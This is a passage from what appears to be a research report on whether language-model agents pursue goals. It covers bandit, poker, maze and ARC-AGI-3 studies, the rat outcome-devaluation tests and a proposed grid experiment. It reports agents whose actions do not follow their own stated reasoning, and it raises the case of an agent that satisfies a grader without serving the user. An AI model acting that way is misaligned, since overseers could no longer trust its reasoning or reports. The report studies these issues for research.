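where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of this button. The second term favours buttons the player knows little about, and it is infinite for an untried button. The player should press the button with the highest score.

In the paper's example, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and should have priority, but then wrote that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try" and pressed green.

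Over 64 sets of buttons, the model's working ranked the right button first 87% of the time. In those cases, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 64%. When the software made the model try every button once at the start, its results came close to UCB's, so the problem was mostly with untried buttons. An agent that prefers a likely reward now to information for later would behave in much the same way, so departing from UCB is not evidence that the model lacks a goal.

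Schmied and colleagues also trained smaller versions of Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, with rewards from the game. After training, the share of buttons tried by the 2-billion-parameter version rose by about 12 percentage points. Its average score in tic-tac-toe against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. According to the abstract, this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but the evidence is indirect because the paper reports the gap only for the 27-billion-parameter model without the training.

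*PaperGuide* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using a version of the test with three options, where a random choice would be right a third of the time. In decisions where its reasoning was correct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to read research papers chose the right option 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. However, the trained model's reasoning was correct in only 16.5% of decisions.

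### Where the mismatch occurs

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that poker agents almost always did what they had decided to do. When a program read the agent's decision from a specially marked line, it found a mismatch with the actual move in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Searching the agents' reasoning for phrases like "should raise" had given much higher rates, 26.4% and 22.0%, because the reasoning mentioned several options and the search often picked out one that the agent went on to reject.

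The published confidence intervals imply that the two Haiku figures come from different sets of decisions, one of about 200 and the other of about 1,900, so the Flash-Lite figures give a more reliable comparison. They show the same large drop.

But the reasoning didn't always support the marked decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42. To stay in, it had to pay a sixth of the resulting pot, so calling would break even at a chance of about 0.167. Haiku correctly restated its instructions, which were to raise if its chance exceeded this figure by more than 0.05. But it called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

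The examples from the two studies follow the same pattern:

| Game | What the working implies | What the model concludes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | press an untried button | press green | presses green |
| Poker | raise | call | calls |

The studies don't conflict, because Schmied and colleagues compare a model's working with its action, whereas Wang's 0.7% and 1.8% come from comparing the conclusion with the action. In both examples, the model acts on its conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the working. Haiku misapplied its own restated rule in 11.3% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1%.

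The close agreement between conclusion and action is also less impressive than it looks, because the action comes straight after the marked line in the same reply and the agent only has to repeat a word.

Haiku's call may still have been consistent with its goal. The rule is a rough guide to good poker, and an agent trying to win chips might have reason to be careful with a middling hand. Haiku misapplied the rule in 13.9% of decisions, but this fell to 6.8% when Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, so an inability to compare two numbers can't explain all of the mismatch.

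### Missing information or failure to use it?

Okcu and colleagues tried to work out how much of an agent's error came from missing information and how much from not acting on the information it had. They recorded 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B in a single 9 × 9 text maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. To estimate what the model believed, they trained probes on its activations to read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for each possible situation s. To estimate what the model preferred, they fitted a value g to each situation so that the model's moves tended to lead to higher values.

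Let T(s, a) be the situation that move a leads to, and let E be the average over possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. If the model makes move m, its expected loss Δ has two parts:

Δ = R + I

R = max over a of E[g(T(s, a))] − E[g(T(s, m))]

I = E[max over a of g(T(s, a))] − max over a of E[g(T(s, a))]

R is the belief–action gap, the value the model loses by not making the best move given its beliefs. I is the value it loses by lacking full information about its situation.

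In an invented example, an agent is equally likely to be on either of two squares and can go up or right:

| Move | Value if on square 1 | Value if on square 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The agent goes right, which gives an average of 3. Going up would have given an average of 5, so R = 5 − 3 = 2. If the agent had known its square, it could have gone up from square 1 and right from square 2, for an average of 6, so I = 6 − 5 = 1. The total loss is 3, and two-thirds of it comes from the agent not acting on what it believed.

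The researchers compared the moves GPT-OSS-20B made when it had to answer at once with those it made after reasoning. With reasoning, average R fell from 0.467 to 0.268 and average I rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become vaguer. In situations the probes had not trained on, they identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The model may still have tracked its position, because the later probes read the last three tokens of the reasoning, where it may mainly be representing its next move.

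The weakest part of the method is the estimate of preferences. In new situations, with four moves to choose from, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it. R is small when the model makes the move that the fitted values predict, so a better fit tends to lower R. The fall in R may therefore partly reflect a better fit rather than a change in how the model uses its beliefs.

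The study also has evidence that doesn't depend on those values. In three decisions where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. But three cases are very few, and the model may have identified the wall only because the question mentioned it.

### Do the words affect the move?

To find out when the model chose its move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it answer immediately. The preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the many traces that clearly stated the choice, the preference had nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore learn of the decision well after the model had effectively made it.

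The model was still choosing its move during the first half of its reasoning, since its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. These changes were rarely corrections of the model's picture of the maze. The researchers checked its answers about nearby walls, the key and the door at 682 changes of preference, and an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases.

"Commitment" may also be too strong a word for the halfway point. The researchers could identify that point only in hindsight, and any sequence of changing preferences has a last change. In 8.9% of cases where the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, it still switched away at least once afterwards.

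In one experiment, the model received the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. When it had to answer at once, it gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made for that prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Another test added a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. Even among cases where the model had been at least 95% sure of its eventual move, it switched to the second choice 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of all cases.

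Editing the model's activations had much less effect. When the researchers added a pattern associated with a particular move to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern. Replacing all of one layer's activations at those tokens with activations from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. But the model could still draw on the rest of the text, so these small effects don't show that it ignores the information in those activations. Arghal and colleagues had the same problem when they copied activations one layer at a time.

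The transplants show that written reasoning can affect the agent's move, which is necessary for a stated plan to count as evidence. But they also cast some doubt on whether the agent pursues the goal. The transplanted reasoning concerned a different situation in the maze, and an agent trying to reach the goal should reject a plan that doesn't fit the grid in its prompt. This agent had no chance to do so because it had to answer immediately. An experimenter could let it continue reasoning after the transplant and see whether it notices the mistake.

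### Rules without tests

An agent can also act on its stated beliefs without finding out whether they are true. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) examined this in ARC-AGI-3, where agents must work out the rules themselves. Their agent used a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

In one game, the goal opens only when a key has the right shape, colour and orientation. The model stepped on a white plus, which turned the key to the right orientation. It concluded that it had collected the plus, and went to the goal. The goal would have opened whether the plus had been collected or had only turned the key, so reaching it could not reveal the mistake. A human player in the same position stepped on the plus again, which undid the match but revealed more about what the plus did. The model later corrected itself, writing that "the plus was NEVER collected".

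The researchers had other AI models read the records of 50 attempts that ended partway through a level. The agent stated a rule in all 50. In the first reading, it was found to have tested the rule before relying on it in 11 attempts, tested it only partly in 25 and not tested it at all in 14. But a second, blind reading of 32 of these attempts found a proper test in 21, compared with 8 of the same 32 in the first reading. It is therefore quite uncertain how often the agent skips the test.

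Some individual cases are clearer. In one attempt, the agent assumed that two squares could not overlap and proposed pressing right to test this, but it pressed down first.

Changing what the agent wrote didn't reliably change how well it played. At points in three games, Aioanei and colleagues restored a failed attempt and let the model continue, either with or without a hint about a colour that had appeared briefly. The model mentioned the colour in 29 of 30 continuations with the hint and 9 of 30 without it, but it completed the level in 14 of 30 either way. At two points in another game, where the failed attempt had overlooked the colour, the model completed the level more often with the hint.

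The researchers also trained the model to check its rules. Among replies that stated a rule, the share that also checked it against the record rose from 18% to 82%, but the model completed fewer levels (55, down from 141). The trained model's replies were more than three times as long, and both versions had the same time limit, so the extra checks may have left too little time to play.

The agent that proposed pressing right and then pressed down is a better example of a stated plan failing to guide behaviour, because the agent that wrongly thought it had collected the plus did act on that belief.

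### Plans after a change

Most of these experiments did not change a game while the agent was playing it. The buttons kept their average payments, the rules of poker stayed the same, and GPT-OSS-20B faced the same maze throughout. ARC-AGI-3 adds new elements from level to level, but these are part of the game.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) came closer to a perturbation test. They edited one detail in saved situations from simulated tasks, then asked models to choose the next action and answer factual questions about the situation. Most of the models picked from a list of options without writing anything. After edits to customer-service records, four models answered every factual question correctly. Yet when an edit meant that company policy required a different action, these four changed their choice in only 22% to 57% of cases. The best of the other models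 did so in 72%.

The models did much better when the text stated a new rule outright. In cooking games with unusual rules, the strong models followed the stated rules in 90% to 99% of situations.

One difficulty was combining facts scattered through a long record. In another test, the researchers built situations in which a few facts and an ordered list of rules determined the right action. JEV, a commercial model, chose correctly 79.1% of the time when given the full record and every time when given only a list of the facts. Adding JEV's own earlier answers about the facts to the full record raised its accuracy to 96.8%. JEV could already report the facts, but did not use them reliably until they were gathered in one place.

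One problem with copying the conversation and asking the agent which key opens the door is that the agent may work out the answer only when asked. It would be better to have the agent write its plan before each move, as part of the game, and then test whether the plan affects its moves.

Suppose the green key replaces the blue one as the one that works, and the agent isn't told. After the blue key fails, the agent writes that it will try the green key. The experimenter then makes two copies of the game, keeping the agent's plan in one and replacing it in the other with an equally fluent plan to try the red key. If the agent goes for the green key in both copies, the written plan probably had little influence on its choice. If it goes for the red key in the second copy, the written plan helped produce its moves. How it responds when the red key fails then shows whether it is still trying to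 get the box.

The experimenter should run each copy many times, because a single success after a change of plan could easily be luck. When Aioanei and colleagues restored failed games at four points and let the model continue without a hint, it completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts.

If an agent's stated plan changes when the key changes, the plan predicts the agent's next moves, and those moves change when the experimenter rewrites the plan, that is good evidence that the agent represents the outcome and uses this representation to choose its actions. Agreement between plan and moves in an unchanged game is much weaker evidence, because an agent recalling a walkthrough can also write "find the key, open the door" and then do it.

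Even after a change, an agent's stated plan may leave out its aim. An agent that fetches the box only to satisfy a grader could write exactly the same plan as one trying to get the box for the user.

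## Would changing the value of the outcome be a better test?

An agent that fetches a box for its contents should stop once it learns that the box is empty. Few of the perturbations described so far test for this. Moving a goal or replacing a key changes how the agent can reach an outcome, but not the outcome's value. The tic-tac-toe variant in which completing a line loses changes the value of an outcome, but the player reads about that change in the rules.

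Psychologists who study animals use a test called outcome devaluation, in which they make an outcome worthless without changing how the animal gets it. An action that depends on the outcome's value should then become less frequent. A habit, which in this field means a response that a familiar situation triggers regardless of what the response now brings, should continue.

### A food the rats no longer wanted

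In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

The researchers then made one group of rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, which gave them an aversion to it. A control group acquired an aversion to the free food instead. All the rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less than the control group did.

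The lever produced no food in the test so that the rats could not learn from the test itself. If pressing had still delivered the disliked food, they might have stopped because of the unpleasant result, which would eventually stop even a rat acting from habit. Instead, they had to combine what the lever used to produce with how they now felt about that food. The control group had been ill too, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

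The effect of devaluation can depend on the amount of training. In a later experiment, Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had made 500 did not.

### Free food

Contingency degradation leaves the outcome as attractive as before but makes the action unnecessary. A common measure of how much an action matters is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

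Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds when it presses and in none of the others, so ΔP is 0.10. The experimenter then starts dropping pellets in 10% of the other seconds too. Pressing is followed by a pellet as often as before, but ΔP is now 0 because pellets are just as likely without it. A rat that presses to get pellets no longer has a reason to press, whereas a habit should persist. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of this research, animals typically press less after such a change.

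Free food might also slow the animal down by making it full. *Controlling one's world* trained marmosets on two actions, each earning a different juice, then compared sessions where the free juice matched the earned one with sessions where it didn't. An animal that fills up on any juice should slow down in both kinds of session, but the action becomes pointless only when the free juice is the same as the earned one.

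Devaluation tests whether an animal responds to changes in how much it wants a result, while contingency degradation tests whether it responds to changes in what its action brings. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes these in terms of desire and belief, and says a goal-directed animal must respond to both kinds of change. In that study, rats treated with the drug MK-801 still responded to the food's value but seemed less sensitive to the link between their action and the food.

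Layout and rule changes mostly test the belief. Devaluation tests the desire, so it complements them and can't replace them.

### Passing without planning, failing without habit

An animal can pass a devaluation test without choosing its action to get the outcome. It may approach a place because it associates the place with food, and approach it less once the food becomes unappealing. The study with MK-801 classified the rats' nose-poking as this kind of approach and found that it was sensitive to the food's value.

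*Predictive representations* (2024) raises a different objection, based on the successor representation, a stored prediction of where each action leads. In a simplified form, an agent with such predictions values an action a as

V(a) = Σ M(a, o) · R(o)

where M(a, o) is how often outcome o has followed the action and R(o) is what the outcome is worth now. Suppose a left door has always led to a gem worth 10 points and a right door to a shell worth 4. When the gem's value falls to 0, the left door's value falls from 10 to 0 and the agent switches to the right door. It has passed the test by multiplying stored numbers, without working out any route.

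If the experimenter instead swaps the passages behind the doors, M is out of date, and this agent will keep choosing the wrong door until it has gone through the doors again. A planner that has seen the swapped passages should choose correctly the first time. This report's definition of goal pursuit requires an agent to adapt when the way to the outcome changes, so a devaluation test needs to be paired with a test that changes the route.

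When devaluation doesn't change behavior, the result is ambiguous too. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that incomplete devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits, because people may keep responding for something they still want a little. The subject may also not know that the value has changed. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats and then tested them when they were less hungry. The reduced hunger had no detectable effect on their lever pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. Apparently, they had to discover that the pellets were less enjoyable when they were less hungry.

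Long practice doesn't reliably produce a habit either. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to their outcomes even after extensive training. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that it has been hard to demonstrate a shift from goal-directed action to habit in people.

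### From a lever to a prompt

The easiest way to devalue gems for a language-model agent is to tell it in writing that they are now worth nothing. If the agent then avoids gems, it may be pursuing points, or it may have taken the sentence as a request to leave gems alone. Experiments with people sometimes announce changes in value too. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants tilted a virtual vending machine left or right for two different rewards. After being told that one reward was now worth fewer credits, they chose without feedback.

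The test is more informative if the agent discovers the change in value somewhere else. Suppose the agent has often taken one route to a gem. The experimenter then puts it in a separate room with a shop, where it sells a few gems and receives nothing. If it then returns to the start and avoids the old route without trying it again, repetition of its earlier moves doesn't explain this, because every earlier round in its input favours that route. Recall of other games doesn't explain it either, since gems are treasure in most of them.

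As with the rats' nose-poking, there may still be a simpler explanation. The agent may steer away from anything labelled "gem" because the word has just appeared next to a zero. The experimenter should therefore hide the gem until the agent has chosen its route. To avoid the gem, the agent then has to combine two facts from different parts of its input: this door leads to a gem, and gems sell for nothing.

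Even so, the illness changed what the rats wanted, while the shop changes how many points a gem brings. The agent's only known reason to want points is that the prompt asks for them. Devaluing the gem therefore shows whether collecting gems serves the larger goal of earning points, which makes it partly another rule change. To devalue the points themselves, the experimenter would have to change the model or change the instruction, which would bring back the problem of compliance.

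*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) takes the last approach. It uses activation steering, which adds a pattern to a model's internal activity. The researchers used steering to make the model's state more positive or negative in connection with one of two zones with meaningless names. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The steering reliably affected the choice, and stronger steering had more effect.

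Steering also changes what the model writes about a zone, and that text stays in its input. To look for an effect beyond the text, the researchers compared the model's choice when it kept its original internal computations with its choice after it reprocessed the same text without steering. This experiment gives value to arbitrary places. Using steering to remove the value of something an agent had learned to obtain would be closer to what Adams and Dickinson did.

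### What researchers have tried

No published experiment appears to have put a language-model agent through the whole procedure, in which the agent practises an action, the outcome is devalued elsewhere without announcement, and the agent is then tested without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe such an experiment in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* but do not run it. Everitt and colleagues list devaluation among the tests for people, but their block-building tasks don't include it. They concede that counting an agent's repeated measurements can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour, the distinction devaluation was designed to make.

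Researchers have used parts of the procedure on other artificial agents. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a simulated agent earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then entering a food magazine. Pairing the food with poison then lowers the food's value to −1. The researchers designed the agent to model the animal experiments, so its behaviour is weak evidence about agents built for other purposes.

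*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses omission, a harsher test related to contingency degradation, in which a reward arrives only if the subject doesn't act. The agent first had between 100 and 2,000 trials in which pressing a lever gave a reward of 1 half the time and leisure always gave 0.1. For the next 750 trials, pressing gave nothing and leisure gave an average of 0.6. Because the agent kept receiving rewards, this test measures how quickly it relearns, whereas Adams and Dickinson's rats had to change their behavior without any new reward to guide them.

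*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest match to the separate room for language models. One prompt describes a lobby that opens onto rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with $10 in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to a chest with $50 in room 6. The model then reads that it has been dropped into room 3 and that the chest in room 5 now holds $100, while the other chest is unchanged. It must say which room it would enter from the lobby to make the most money. The right answer changes from room 2 to room 1, although the model has not read about anyone walking the whole route again. In another version, the doors change instead, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5.

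Across several maps, GPT-4 averaged 0.67 out of 1 after changes in reward and 0.60 after changes in the doors, compared with 0.58 for finding the most valuable path before any change. It scored only 0.21 on another kind of reward change that required a new policy. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not plan. They suspected that models succeeded on small maps because the prompt described every path, so the models had only one step to revise.

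That conclusion is out of date. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) found that models with more than about ten billion parameters inferred relationships that the text did not state, even between things with invented names. The models mainly stored links between pairs and combined them afterwards, instead of placing everything on one map. This is some evidence against the idea that models rely on ready-made predictions of distant outcomes, though the tasks tested reasoning about relationships, not the pursuit of a reward.

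The prompts about rooms also gave the model little to unlearn, because it had read about each route once and been asked to choose between them only once before the change. A correct answer therefore shows that it can draw the inference, but not that it can overcome a routine. Having a planner doesn't guarantee success. Momennejad and colleagues cite earlier work in which three reinforcement-learning agents that learn a model of their environment, including MuZero, failed to adapt to changes in reward.

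In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that did have a routine. They fine-tuned seven models on recorded behaviour in a simulated household, a science game and an online shop. At various points in training, they took a saved situation and replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong, leaving the rest of the input unchanged. For example, if the recorded action was to choose blue, the new task might ask for red.

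In most settings, the models repeated the old action more often as training went on, much as Adams's rats became less sensitive with practice. One model correctly restated that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in the drawer, so misreading the task can't explain the mistake. But the prompt stated the new task, so this is a test with an announced change. The models had also learned by imitating recorded actions, mostly without reward. The only model Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning was small, and it too repeated the old action more often by the end.

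They also replaced the task with "xxxx" and allowed the agent to ask what it should do. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of its replies in the household and 94.6% in the shop. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested a next step and 28.9% when it did not. Some of these actions may have been reasonable guesses about an interrupted task, but they still show that sensible-looking action is weak evidence that an agent is using its stated goal.

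### A combined experiment

One experiment on small grids could vary three things: whether the outcome loses its value, whether a message announces this, and whether the objects are familiar. The text grids of Arghal and colleagues would be a good basis. In this example, A is the agent, L and R are doors, and the question marks hide what is behind them:

```
#########
#???#???#
#???#???#
##L###R##
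#_______#
####A####
#########
```

One door leads to a gem and the other to a shell. The agent is prompted to earn as many points as possible by selling what it finds. It plays 20 rounds in which a gem sells for 10 points and a shell for 4. In five of those rounds the gem's door is locked, so the agent also learns where the shell is.

One price then changes. In half the grids, gems become worthless and shells still sell for 4. In the other half, which serve as the control, shells become worthless and gems still sell for 10. The control follows Adams and Dickinson, whose control rats also learned to dislike a food. The agent either reads the new price in a message or discovers it in a closed room by selling three gems and three shells. Then it returns to the start and chooses a door. The round ends as the door opens, so the agent learns nothing from its choice.

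In half of the grids, invented words replace "gem" and "shell", with new words for each grid. Molinaro and colleagues similarly replaced the names of the potions and ingredients in their game with words such as "dax", and their conclusions still held.

The three factors have two options each, which gives eight conditions. In the table, the usual door is the one that led to the more valuable object during the 20 rounds.

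| What explains the choices | Favourite worthless, announced | Favourite worthless, discovered | Other object worthless | Effect of invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit | other door | other door | usual door | none |
| Compliance with messages, otherwise repetition | other door | usual door | usual door | none |
| Imitation of earlier rounds | usual door | usual door | usual door | none |
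| Recall that gems are treasure | usual door | usual door | usual door | no steady preference |
| A harness that tracks prices and routes | other door | other door | usual door | none |
| Capability failure | some errors | probably more errors | few errors, because the old choice is still right | perhaps more errors |

The main result is the percentage of grids in which the agent takes the usual door when the other object is worthless, minus the percentage in which it does so when its favourite object is worthless. This difference should be close to 100 percentage points if the agent is pursuing a goal, whether or not there is a message, and zero if it is imitating or recalling.

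The agent would behave the same way in this test whether it was pursuing a goal or its harness was tracking prices for it, so the experimenter also has to run the agent without the price-tracking software. To detect capability failures, the experimenter can ask a copy of the agent what each object sells for and what is behind each door, as in the test with the coloured keys.

An agent that relied on stored predictions would also pass all eight conditions. A further set of grids would therefore keep the prices the same but swap the passages behind the doors, and let the agent see the swap from a separate starting point. The number of practice rounds could also vary, perhaps from 5 to 50, to test whether repetition makes the agent less sensitive to the change.

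If the experimenter instead trains the routine into the model's weights, a useful control would be Schulz and Scheuber's "told copy", which reads the training history but doesn't go through the training. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the result doesn't show that training had any effect beyond that of reading the history.

### How many grids?

Suppose the agent takes the usual door in 80% of control grids and 60% of grids where its favourite is worthless. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the experimenter needs about

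n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

grids per condition. Eighty is a sensible round number, which makes 640 for the eight conditions. A difference near 100 points would be obvious from far fewer. But asking whether the effect is 20 points larger with an announcement than without one means comparing two differences, and that takes roughly 160 grids per condition.

These have to be 80 different grids, drawn independently. Running one grid 80 times mostly measures how the agent behaves in that grid, where a quirk of the layout or the wording may decide every run. If the experimenter runs k grids m times each, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same grid, the effective sample size is

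n_effective = k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With 8 grids, 10 runs on each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same grid, the 80 runs provide as much information as about 15 independent runs (80 / 5.5). Momennejad and colleagues generated 30 replies to each prompt for some models, partly at a setting that makes replies nearly identical, so those repeats add little evidence about planning in general. Liu and colleagues addressed this problem by calculating uncertainty from whole source tasks instead of single replies.

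### A new conversation

An agent that passes every part of the experiment has used an object's current value and information about the doors to choose a route it rarely took before. It may still pursue points only because of an instruction in its input.

Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states that disappear in a new conversation from states that survive because they are in the model's weights. The experimenter could apply this to goals by starting a new conversation with the same grid, a list of what is behind each door and what it sells for, and no instruction to earn anything. If the agent chooses doors at random, the goal disappeared with the earlier prompt. If it still heads for the more valuable object, it may have a default objective of raising the score, or it may have guessed that someone who lists prices wants it to earn points.
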